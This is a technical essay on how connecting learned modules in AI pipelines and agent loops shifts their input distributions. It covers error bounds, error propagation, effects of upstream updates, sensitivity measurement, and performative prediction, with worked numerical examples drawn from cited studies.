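# How composition changes the inputs of learned modules in AI pipelines and agent loops

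## What does a test of one module establish, and what can composition change?

A compound AI system connects several components, at least one of them a machine-learning model, so that the output of one becomes the input of another. A voice assistant may pass a recording through a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. An agent built on a language model runs in a loop in which it takes in the state of a task, acts, and takes in the result. Engineers usually test the parts one at a time, because a part takes less work to test than the whole system and its failures are easier to trace. But a part that passed its test can still fail once it is in place. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes according to the boundary between components where the failure occurred. This collection of incidents shows that such failures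 happen, but not how common they are. One reason they happen is that connecting a part to other parts changes the inputs it receives, so they differ from the inputs covered by its test.

### Modules, inputs and error rates

A module is any component that maps an input to an output, possibly with some randomness. A learned module gets this mapping from data. An interface is where one module's output becomes another's input. The analyst partly chooses where one module ends and the next begins. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which is one component to an outside auditor and a series of components to its provider.

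Language models usually sample their outputs, so the same input can lead to different results on different runs. A Markov kernel models this by assigning each input a probability distribution over outputs. An ordinary function is the special case in which one output has probability 1 for each input. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) describes whole language-model pipelines this way. Each node takes the outputs of its parent nodes and returns a distribution over its own possible outputs, which may be free text, a ranked list or a category.

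Now fix a standard of correctness, and let e(x) be the probability that the module's output on input x is wrong. A tester never sees e(x) for every x. She draws inputs from some distribution P, the test distribution, and counts the errors, which gives an estimate of the average

err(P) = Σ P(x) · e(x).

The module determines e and the tester determines P, so a reported error rate, err(P), describes the module and a distribution together. Inside the composed system, the inputs follow another distribution Q, called the induced distribution. Nobody chose Q; it results from what the other parts do. The system's users experience err(Q), which the test did not measure. The difference between P and Q is the composition-induced shift.

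In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) asked a language model to revise 357 Python programs that already passed their unit tests. The model broke 28 of them when its input contained only the task and the program, and 100 when Reitich added a helper text from a second model. The model, core instruction, decoding settings and tests were the same in both runs. This seems to support Reitich's conclusion that such rates are "not fixed properties of a model".

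*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats end-to-end tests of the whole system, in the setting where it will run, as indispensable before deployment. But these tests are expensive, and their results may no longer hold once someone replaces a part. Nilayam and Nayak also point out that a whole-system test detects a bad answer without locating the cause. It is therefore useful to know how much of a module's test result carries over to the whole system.

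### Where the shift comes from

Upstream modules are the most familiar source of changed inputs. In speech translation, a recogniser transcribes speech and a translator translates the transcript. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, note that developers have typically trained the two on separate collections, the recogniser on speech and the translator on written text. The translator then receives unpunctuated, hesitant spoken language, which differs from its training data even when every word of the transcript is right.

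A feedback loop can also change a module's inputs. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and uses the predictions to help decide who gets promotions. The promotions change what those customers do, so the next month's data describe a population the system has already acted on.

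Finally, an agent's own trajectory shifts its inputs. If an assistant with a memory notes the wrong date for a user's flight, that note is part of its input the next day. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) studies this by injecting an error and checking over successive rounds whether it remains in memory, appears in ordinary responses and can be elicited by a targeted question. This is loosely a feedback loop too, but it closes within a single task or a single user's history, whereas the company's loop runs through other people and takes weeks.

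### Error propagation

A wrong output downstream can come from error propagation rather than shift, meaning that the module handles its input as it should but the input is wrong. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example. A German speaker says that Mogadischu is the capital of Somalia, the translation model writes "UgoDIShu", and the synthesiser voices that text as it should, producing unintelligible speech. Some of the damage may still be due to an unfamiliar input, because strings with capitals in the middle are presumably rare in ordinary text. Text normalisation split this one into four words, and the synthesiser pronounced two of them as single letters.

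The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Sperber and Paulik list methods that reduce error propagation by keeping several candidate transcripts instead of committing to one, and *When End-to-End is Overkill* (2025) likewise passes multiple candidates to the translator. The usual remedies for the mismatch between spoken and written language are to adapt the translator to speech or to insert punctuation before translation. Recordings that the recogniser transcribes perfectly help distinguish the two problems, because only the mismatch remains.

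Measured data tend to mix the two. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, reports on a pipeline in which earlier steps feed an adjudication step. On one path, adjudication had a weighted error rate of 31.41% when the earlier output was clean and 47.45% when it was imperfect. This 16-point gap may partly reflect difficulty rather than propagation, because entries that are hard for the earlier step are probably hard for the later one too, and that alone would produce a gap. Entries with upstream faults accounted for only 15.73% of the erroneous words downstream, so most of the errors arose on clean inputs. To separate the effects, a tester has to grade the module twice, once against the input it received and once against the original task.

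### Easy and hard inputs

A shift in a module's inputs can change its error rate even when the module stays the same. For example, a module that sorts customer-support messages might err on 2% of easy messages and 30% of hard ones. On a test set of 90% easy messages, its error rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If an upstream filter then settles five out of six easy messages by itself, 15 easy and 10 hard messages out of every 100 reach the module. The mix is now 60% easy, and the error rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%.

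The module's error rate has nearly tripled although the module hasn't changed, so an engineer who inspects it for a fault will find none. In this example, the system may even have improved. The module used to make 4.8 errors per 100 incoming messages and now makes 3.3, so the system makes fewer errors overall if the filter adds fewer than 1.5 of its own.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide such a drop into three parts: the loss from inputs that are hard but familiar, the loss from a changed relation between input and correct answer, and the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training. Their motivating example is a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy on data from West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% on data from Maryland. For the support messages, the changed-relation term is zero. Their formula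 attributes 2.3 points of the 8.4-point rise to familiar inputs and 6.1 to inputs that became more frequent, though Cai and colleagues warn that the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

The same effect shows up with real models. Using arithmetic problems of five depths, Reitich predicted how accurate a model would be after seeing another model's worked solution. Predictions from pooled rates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of depths stayed the same. When Reitich reweighted the same outcomes to put all the weight on a single depth, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

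### Two bounds on the damage

Often nobody knows which inputs are hard. We may still be able to infer something about err(Q) from err(P) and the distance between P and Q. The standard measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. For discrete inputs, it equals the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all inputs x that are more likely under Q than under P. For the support messages it is 0.3, the probability that moved from easy to hard messages.

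The distance bound states that

err(Q) ≤ err(P) + TV(P, Q).

To prove this, we write err(Q) − err(P) as Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · e(x). Terms where Q(x) is smaller than P(x) are at most zero, so dropping them cannot lower the sum. In the remaining terms, e(x) is at most 1, and replacing it with 1 gives the total variation distance.

The ratio bound uses the largest density ratio M, the maximum of Q(x)/P(x):

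err(Q) ≤ M · err(P).

Since Q(x) = P(x) · Q(x)/P(x) and the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most M, the sum Σ Q(x) · e(x) is at most M times Σ P(x) · e(x). For this to hold, P must give nonzero probability to every input that can occur under Q.

In the example, the distance bound allows an error rate of up to 34.8%, because it covers the case where the module fails on every input that became more frequent. The hard messages became four times as frequent, so the ratio bound gives 4 × 4.8% = 19.2%. The actual error rate was 13.2%. Neither bound is better in general. The ratio bound shrinks in proportion to the test error, so a module with no errors under P has none under Q. But it gives no useful limit if even one input in a million is of a kind that P never produces, whereas such rare inputs barely change the distance bound.

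Both proofs use the same function e under P and under Q, and that assumption can fail without any change in the module. Sperber and Paulik discuss the sentence "this is my niece, Lucy". A speaker's intonation shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person addressed, but the transcript is the same in both cases, and Japanese needs a different sentence for each. If the translator moves to a setting where the previously rarer meaning is common, its error rate can rise even though the distribution of transcripts is the same in both settings and the total variation distance is therefore zero.

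### Why the bounds say little about text

Suppose an upstream language model never writes a certain bullet symbol, but after an update writes it with probability 1% at each position. A text of 500 positions then contains the symbol with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Under the old model that probability was zero, so the total variation distance is at least 0.993 and the distance bound permits an error rate of 100%. Yet the symbol may not affect the downstream module at all. *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification* (Xu, Bastani and Bastani, 2021) proves the general fact that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of δ at each step can accumulate to 1 − (1 − δ)^T over T steps.

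The ratio bound also fails, because the bullet symbol makes the ratio infinite. Even without new symbols, if positions are independent and some word is 1.1 times as likely as before at each of them, the largest ratio over 100 positions is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) is about causal inference, but its mathematics applies here too. If the ratio stays between 1/M and M, no classifier that sees equal numbers of samples from P and Q can tell them apart with accuracy above M/(M + 1). So if a classifier can tell the new upstream model's texts from the old one's with 99% accuracy, the ratio must reach at least 99 in one direction or the other. The paper also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio, which cannot exceed log M. By the chain rule, this divergence is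 a sum of non-negative terms, one for each position. With M = 10 and 500 positions, the average term must stay below 0.005, so the two sources have to agree almost perfectly at almost every word.

Practitioners end up measuring quantities that can't be used in either bound. Nilayam and Nayak define an evaluation as faithful when the divergence between production and evaluation distributions is small, but in their experiment on 1,500 runs of a commercial pipeline, they report the average distance between actual outputs and the expected outputs in the evaluation set. This distance ranged from 0.047 at one node to 0.696 at the node that writes the answer, except at a third node, where a score of 0.900 had more to do with how the evaluation set was built. The distance is useful, but size alone can mislead. According to *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026), the harm from patching one module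 of a language-model pipeline depends on the direction of the resulting change downstream, not on its magnitude.

If e(x) depends only on a coarse summary of the input, such as whether it is easy or hard, then both bounds hold for the distribution of the summary, which can stay similar even when the texts differ greatly. The bullet symbol then doesn't affect the bounds. This works in principle, but someone has to find the summary. In Reitich's arithmetic problems, the generator supplied it. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, Reitich tried six visible features, including length and sentence count, and they captured little of the variation at the sample sizes available. I expect a summary to be even harder to find for ordinary business text.

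### Many steps without any shift

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when the modules' input distributions stay the same. In the independent-steps model, a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and the task succeeds only if every step does. The task therefore succeeds with probability p^n. For a 100-step task, that probability is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%.

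In this model, the module is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1, so a drop in success over longer runs is not by itself evidence of shift. A drop steeper than p^n would be evidence of shift. This can happen when a system's errors lead it into unfamiliar situations, and in imitation learning the worst-case total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

The model also assumes that nothing repairs an error, which is often false. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examined 21,238 continuations after a deliberate disturbance to one step of a language model's written reasoning. The language model silently bypassed the error in 45.3% of them, corrected it in 26.9% and propagated it in 27.8%. At a 1% error rate per step, 100 steps would succeed about 76% of the time if only 27.8% of errors were fatal, compared with 37% if all were. The 76% figure is only illustrative, because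 propagation ranged from 16.2% to 96.8% between subtasks of a single benchmark. The labelling method also affected the results. On GSM8K, the measured share of bypasses rose from 41% to 94.5% when a judge model replaced a fixed rule.

Success above p^n does not prove repair, either. If half of all tasks have perfectly reliable steps and the other half have steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average step succeeds 99% of the time. About 57% of 100-step tasks then succeed without any repair.

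## What happens downstream when an upstream module changes?

An update to one module changes the inputs of every module that uses its output, directly or through other modules. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why such updates are hard to contain, and calls the problem entanglement. A model that combines several signals gives each one a weight that depends on the others, so when the distribution of one signal changes, the right weights for the rest may change too.

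Correction cascades make the downstream effects of an upstream change worse. A team with a model for one problem may solve a slightly different one by training a small second model to correct the first model's output. Another team may then correct the correction. Each model is fitted to the errors of the one before it, so eventually an improvement to any single model can make the whole system less accurate. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock.

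Their paper describes these patterns but doesn't measure them. Later work has measured some of them. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) compared 32 combinations of components around a small language model on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents. Over ten random seeds, the model averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with every component switched on, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool use alone scored higher in eight of the ten seeds.

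### When the downstream module stays as it was

Suppose an upstream model estimates a 30% risk whenever the true risk is 20%, and a downstream rule, tuned on these estimates, rejects applications at 30% or above. If someone corrects the upstream model, it estimates a 20% risk for the same applications, and the rule accepts them. The rule now makes worse decisions even though its inputs are more accurate, because its threshold was tuned to the old estimates.

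An update can also raise a module's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the inputs that matter downstream. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) give the example of a character recogniser that reads receipts for a fraud filter, whose list of spoofed company names includes "Nlke", with an l in place of the i. They trained one recogniser on a small clean dataset and an updated one on a dataset five times as large, in which they had swapped some labels between similar characters. Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the calculated chance of misreading "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86.4%, because accuracy on the letter l fell from 77% to 17%. The figures imply that the chance of reading all three of the other letters correctly rose from about 58% to 80%, which was far too little to compensate.

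The filter is right to let "Nike" pass, so this is an error propagated from upstream. The example is a calculation from single-character accuracy that assumes errors are independent, not a test of a working fraud filter.

The evidence from language-model pipelines is harder to interpret. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* studied a customer-service pipeline with a query rewriter, a planner, a router that picks the next tool, and a response generator. The router contributed most to failures, but adding five worked corrections to its prompt raised the system's failure score by 0.243 with one base model and 0.683 with another, and left it about the same with a third. For scale, the first model's failure score averaged 1.87 in runs where the first action was right and 4.69 in runs where it was wrong.

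The paper's explanation is that the downstream modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. One of its results seems to count against this. When the experimenters replaced the router's output with a stored correct action, the first model's failure score fell by 2.007, but modules that relied on the router's errors should have performed worse without them. Perhaps the corrections instead made the router worse, which would also raise the failure score because it adds up the faults of all four modules.

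### Why retraining may not help

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining a downstream module on its new inputs may not be enough to fix a mismatch. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that lowers an upstream model's error on its own test but raises the error of some downstream model, even after engineers retrain that model.

Let v be the upstream model, w the downstream model, and L the expected downstream loss. Let w\* be the best conceivable predictor, w† the best predictor that sees only v's output, and w_H the best such predictor in the class that w comes from, for example linear classifiers. Then

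L(w∘v) − L(w\*) = [L(w†∘v) − L(w\*)] + [L(w_H∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w_H∘v)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Wu and colleagues call the three brackets upstream error, approximation error and estimation error. Only the estimation error contains w. If engineers update v but not w, the mismatch between v and w appears in the estimation error. Retraining w can reduce that error but not the other two.

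Upstream error rises when an update discards information that the downstream task needs. An image model may become better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which makes its output useless to a downstream model that identifies breeds. Approximation error rises when the new outputs are more accurate but the downstream model is too simple to use them. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upstream model v assigns each example a position in the plane, and the downstream model w separates two classes with a straight line. The updated positions are closer to the truth, but no straight line separates the classes as well as before. Estimation error can rise even after retraining. In another illustration, a suitable curve exists for the new positions, but six training examples are too few to find it.

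When a pipeline has two upstream models, correcting one can make the final output worse. Suppose one model estimates the labour cost of a repair, another estimates the cost of parts, and a third computes the total. If the labour model wrongly includes some parts that the parts model misses, the total is right. Once someone corrects the labour model, the total is too low. Retraining the third model cannot fully repair this, because neither input now includes the cost of those parts. Wu and colleagues call this upstream compatibility error.

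They also tested a system like one a self-driving car might use, on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes. One model compares the images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, the distance it moves between the images. Depth is a constant divided by disparity, so a fixed program can turn the disparities into a cloud of 3D points. Separate models then detect cars and pedestrians from the images and the points. The original disparity model was trained to minimise errors in depth, and the updated one to minimise errors in disparity. The test also measures errors in disparity, so the test error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The table shows the detectors' average precision in 3D, where higher is better, after they were trained separately for each disparity model.

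| Detector | With original disparity model | With updated disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

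For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. At long range, a small disparity error produces a large depth error, so the original model had learned to be accurate there. The updated model's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond 20 metres, and most cars are relatively far away.

The pedestrian test covers only people within 20 metres, where the updated disparities are better. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had probably become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training set, both detectors did better with the updated disparity model than with the original. Point-RCNN, though, only recovered to 34.20, about the same as the 34.42 it had reached with the original disparity model and the full training set.

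The results are single values without a spread across training runs, so the drops of about one point for cars are weak evidence. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain by chance.

### Measuring how far a change travels

Nobody can compute w\* or w† for a real pipeline, so this decomposition explains failures better than it predicts them. *QUIVER*, the framework by Nilayam and Nayak, measures something more accessible: how much a module's output changes when an upstream output changes. They ran the same inputs through a pipeline repeatedly and compared the runs. Even with randomness switched off as far as the service allowed, the outputs varied. For an edge from module i to module j, the sensitivity is

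σ_ij = average of d_j / d_i,

where d_i and d_j are the distances between the two runs' outputs at i and at j. The average covers only pairs of runs in which d_i exceeds 0.01. Two categories have distance 0 or 1, two sets have a distance equal to the share of elements they don't have in common, and for texts the distance comes from numerical embeddings. An edge with a sensitivity above 1 amplifies changes, and one with a sensitivity below 1 absorbs them. The sensitivity matrix collects these values for all edges.

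System P, a commercial assistant with a planning loop, had sensitivities between 0.295 and 1.128. The highest was on the edge from the query rewriter to document retrieval, where the average ratio was 1.128 but the median was 0.650. Most changes shrank on that edge, but a minority grew considerably, for instance when a single new word in the query changed which documents were retrieved.

System Q, another commercial assistant, amplified changes much more. Sensitivity was 9.018 from its fast planner to its reranker, which reorders search results, but only 0.341 from the reranker to the module that writes the answer. So the reranker's output varied a great deal but had little influence on the answer. The team removed the reranker, and Nilayam and Nayak report that answers became better and more stable, though they give no figures.

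They also used HotpotQA to test a public pipeline that writes a query, retrieves documents, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers. The sensitivity was 3.230 from the first query to the second and 0.282 from the second retrieval to the answer.

The System P team raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20 without updating the expected outputs in the evaluation set. Tests of the whole system missed the problem, but the framework's distribution faithfulness check, which measures how well test data match production data, showed large gaps at three modules in the fields that refer to passages. Without this check, engineers might have blamed the modules for the lower scores. Instead, the team regenerated the test data.

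### Do sensitivities multiply?

Nilayam and Nayak estimate one module's influence on another several steps away by multiplying the sensitivities along the path. They checked this for two pairs of modules in System P. From the rewriter to the composer, which writes the answer, the product was 0.356 and the measured value was 0.366. From the module that classifies the user's message to the composer, the product was 0.916 and the measured value was 0.879.

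I find this agreement less reassuring than it looks. Three paths lead from the rewriter to the composer, and multiplying the edge values along each gives 0.356, 0.353 and 0.317. In calculus, effects along parallel paths add up, which here would give about 1.03. The edges probably don't measure separate effects, because when the rewriter's output changes, the change at the planner already includes whatever arrived through retrieval.

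Multiplying the published sensitivities underestimates the measured sensitivity even in the HotpotQA pipeline, which is a single chain and so should be the easier case. From the first query to the second retrieval, the product is 1.369 × 0.823 × 1.049 = 1.18, but the measured value is 3.606. With a different retriever, the product is 1.28 and the measured value is 2.919.

Part of the reason is noise. The second query differed by 0.280 on average even when the first query was practically the same in both runs. If the first query changes by 0.05 and the second by the usual 0.28, the ratio is 5.6, even though the first change may not have affected the second query. Correlation between edges can also raise the average combined factor. Suppose each of two consecutive edges halves a change in 80% of runs and triples it in 20%, so each averages 1. If both edges triple the change in the same runs,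 the average combined factor is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.

Large changes are also a problem, because multiplication assumes that the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the change. Distances between categories, sets and ranked lists cannot exceed 1, so an edge can amplify such a change ninefold only if the change starts below about 0.11. In System Q, the average change was 0.180 at the fast planner and 0.538 at the reranker, so it grew by a factor of three rather than nine.

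Multiplication doesn't work at all when the execution path changes. Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewriter's prompt in System P, which changed the rewriter's output by 0.7 or more on average, and 37.5% of runs then took a different path, compared with 12.9% in ordinary repeated runs. In borderline cases, the change was about 0.225 at the rewriter, 0.367 at retrieval and only 0.01 at the planner. The planner's small change included a switch from one category to another, so the pipeline took a different route, although a distance of 0.01 would suggest almost no effect after the planner. Other interventions added or removed a module, so one of the two runs had no output from that module to compare.

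Sensitivities can therefore help engineers decide which edges to test after a small update. After a large change to a prompt, model or index, engineers have to estimate the sensitivities again, as Nilayam and Nayak recommend.

### Tracing a shift to its source

Engineers often notice a shift without knowing of any update. Leest and colleagues propose drawing the system as a causal map, with arrows from each variable to the variables it helps determine. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes, or just its distribution if the map shows none. When a variable shifts, its own mechanism or one further upstream must have changed.

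In their example, a company tries to keep customers from leaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of customers are young, and that 50% of young customers and 20% of the others are active on a given day. The overall activity rate is 32%. Then the share of young customers rises to 60%, and in the same week a parsing error loses the records of a fifth of the active customers in each group. The recorded rates fall to 40% for young customers and 16% for the others, so the overall recorded rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 16% = 30.4%.

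The rate has barely moved because two large changes nearly cancel. An analyst can separate their effects by swapping in the new mechanisms one at a time. The new age mix raises the rate by 6 points without the parsing error and by 4.8 points with it, or 5.4 on average. The parsing error lowers the rate by 6.4 points under the old age mix and by 7.6 under the new one, or 7 on average. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the total change of −1.6 points.

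Leest and colleagues organise the search into three views. The view of the whole system shows which team's subsystem is responsible, the view of that subsystem shows which part of it changed, and the view of the environment shows whether a change in the outside world could explain the shift. The remedy depends on the cause. The company should retrain its models if customers have changed for good, but if the parser is broken it should fix the parser, because retraining would fit the models to faulty records.

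This proposal has not yet been tested in experiments. It requires engineers to trace individual records through the entire system, which current tools rarely support. Each organisation in an AI supply chain also generally sees only the components it manages, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* points out. For language models, engineers would also have to estimate a distribution over texts given other texts, which is difficult.

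### The cost of retraining everything downstream

When the upstream change is deliberate, retraining the downstream modules is often sensible, but it takes more work as the system grows. A module's final training can start only when all the modules upstream of it are finished, so an update at the start of a long chain means retraining the later modules one after another. Wu and colleagues note that a single model may have thousands of dependents. Sculley and colleagues add that some of these may be undeclared consumers, systems that read a model's output from files or logs without its owner's knowledge. The owner can't schedule retraining for these systems.

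Retraining a module is an upstream change for any module that uses its output. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Both classifiers in a pair were right about 70.5% of the time, but on average the second misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly.

Training all the modules together would let downstream errors guide the upstream models. Wu and colleagues explain that this is often infeasible because a cloud provider may own some of the models, others run in incompatible software, and some don't allow the gradient calculations that joint training needs. As a partial substitute, *Optimas* (2025) learns a local reward for each component that should rise and fall with the whole system's score, so engineers can improve a component while running the rest of the system less often.

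Engineers can also try to limit how many modules they test after an update. Nilayam and Nayak calculate a drift budget for each edge, the amount of upstream change beyond which the downstream output is likely to vary more than it does in ordinary repeated runs. Engineers skip the downstream test if the update stays within the budget. In their data, some edges had a budget of zero, while on others no observed change exceeded the budget. The budget concerns only the size of a change, so engineers could miss a small but harmful one.

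Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old upstream output until someone has vetted the new version. This prevents surprises, but the copy becomes outdated and the team has to maintain several versions at once.

The upstream owner can also train the new model to stay compatible with the old one. Srivastava and colleagues tested a method that gives extra weight to training examples the old model got right. On an image-recognition task with some mislabelled cars and trucks, the method improved both accuracy and compatibility, although accuracy on cars and trucks remained lower than with clean labels. The method preserves only the old model's correct answers, so it doesn't help a downstream module that depends on the old model's errors, as in a correction cascade.

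## What happens when a system's outputs shape its later inputs?

In a feedback loop, a system changes its own inputs just by running, even when no engineer updates an upstream module. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data. But if a company uses the model to offer promotions to customers likely to leave, the retrained model picks different customers, and the data change again. Whether the model and the data eventually stabilize depends on how strongly the model affects the data.

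### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, model such cases with a distribution map D, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. If θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an example z, the performative risk is

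PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ).

This corresponds to err(Q), except that Q now depends on the module, so any attempt to improve the module also changes the distribution on which its errors are measured.

Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the going price of an item, and sellers respond to it, so the price becomes 1 + εθ. The website then retrains, which here means adopting the latest price as its new estimate. The table starts from an estimate of 0, which produces a price of 1.

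| Retraining | Estimate, ε = 0.5 | Error once deployed | Estimate, ε = 1.2 | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 3.64 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.063 | 5.37 | 2.07 |

With ε = 0.5, the estimate approaches 2, where estimate and price agree, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. With ε = 1.2, estimate and price would agree at −5, but each retraining multiplies the distance from −5 by 1.2, so the estimate grows without limit. Every retrained estimate in the table fits its training data perfectly, and a test on held-out data from the same period would show zero error in both cases.

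Perdomo and colleagues generalise this example. They call D ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by a distance d changes the data distribution by at most εd. They measure the change in the distribution with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation distance would not work for the price example, because it equals 1 whenever the price changes, however slightly.

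The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in θ at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ. And its gradient in θ must change by at most β times the distance that a data point moves (the theorem requires a similar limit for changes in θ). Now change the deployed model by d. The data move by at most εd, so the gradient changes by at most βεd, and with curvature of at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most βεd/γ. If ε < γ/β, this is less than d, and repeated retraining converges to a single model θ\*. After k retrainings,

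‖θ_k − θ\*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ\*‖.

For squared error β equals γ, so the threshold is 1, as in the price example.

Retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions is missing. For example, the loss yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, is linear in θ and so has no curvature. If the outcome y equals εθ, a positive θ makes y positive, and the best new θ is −1. That makes y negative, so the best θ becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

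Sometimes no prediction can come true, so retraining has nothing to converge to. This happens, for example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount a 1954 result by Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, by Simon. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true after it is published. This is because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must touch the diagonal. Even when such a forecast exists, retraining may move away from it, as it does from −5 in the price example.

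### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that results from deploying it. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The two can differ, and Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

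For example, suppose a model predicts an event with probability 0.5 + θ, and the event then happens with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable model predicts 64.3%, which matches how often the event happens, and its expected squared error is 0.2296. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the event happens only 67.5% of the time, and the error is 0.225. The optimal model overstates the probability, but doing so makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the error more than the overstatement increases it.

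A model can reduce performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, and steering means pushing the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have an error of 0.2411, so someone comparing the two offline would reject it. Its advantage comes entirely from steering, which may not benefit the people being steered.

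Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never contradict it. Accuracy on current data is therefore weak evidence that a model in a loop does any good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes, but that such predictions are often undesirable. The difference between a stable and an optimal model matters less when the data respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to ε, the strength of that response, if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data.

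### Which assumptions neural networks break

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to large language models. The condition for repeated retraining is hard to meet even with simple models. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, which used a logistic regression on ten features, it held only when ε was 0.01.

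Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, recover a convergence guarantee by assuming that the data respond to the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This seems reasonable, since users see only the predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even if it isn't in the parameters, so with a few further conditions, retraining converges to a stable classifier or at least to a small region around one.

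In return, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter definition of sensitivity. They measure changes in the data with the χ² divergence, the average squared amount by which the density ratio differs from 1. It is infinite if deploying one model produces inputs that never occur when another is deployed. Their motivating example is a social network where users edit and resubmit rejected posts. They model this by redrawing some of the post's features from a fixed distribution, so no new kinds of input appear. In free text, new kinds of input can appear, and a new bullet symbol makes the χ² divergence infinite, just as it makes the ratio bound useless.

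The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions to systems whose data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. Language models' training data, for example, include internet text produced by the models people have used so far.

### Training on model outputs

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that generative models lose the rare parts of the original distribution when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs. They called this model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding each model's outputs to the existing data instead of replacing it.

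Suppose one of 100 training texts belongs to a rare category, and a model trained on them writes texts of that category 1% of the time. If the next model trains only on 100 of these outputs, the category is missing from its training data with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and no later model can bring it back. If every later model is trained this way and reproduces the shares in its training data, the category eventually disappears with probability 99% and becomes the only one left with probability 1%. If each model instead adds 100 texts to a growing pool that the next model trains on, the original text stays in the training data. The category's share then drifts with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points, however many generations follow.

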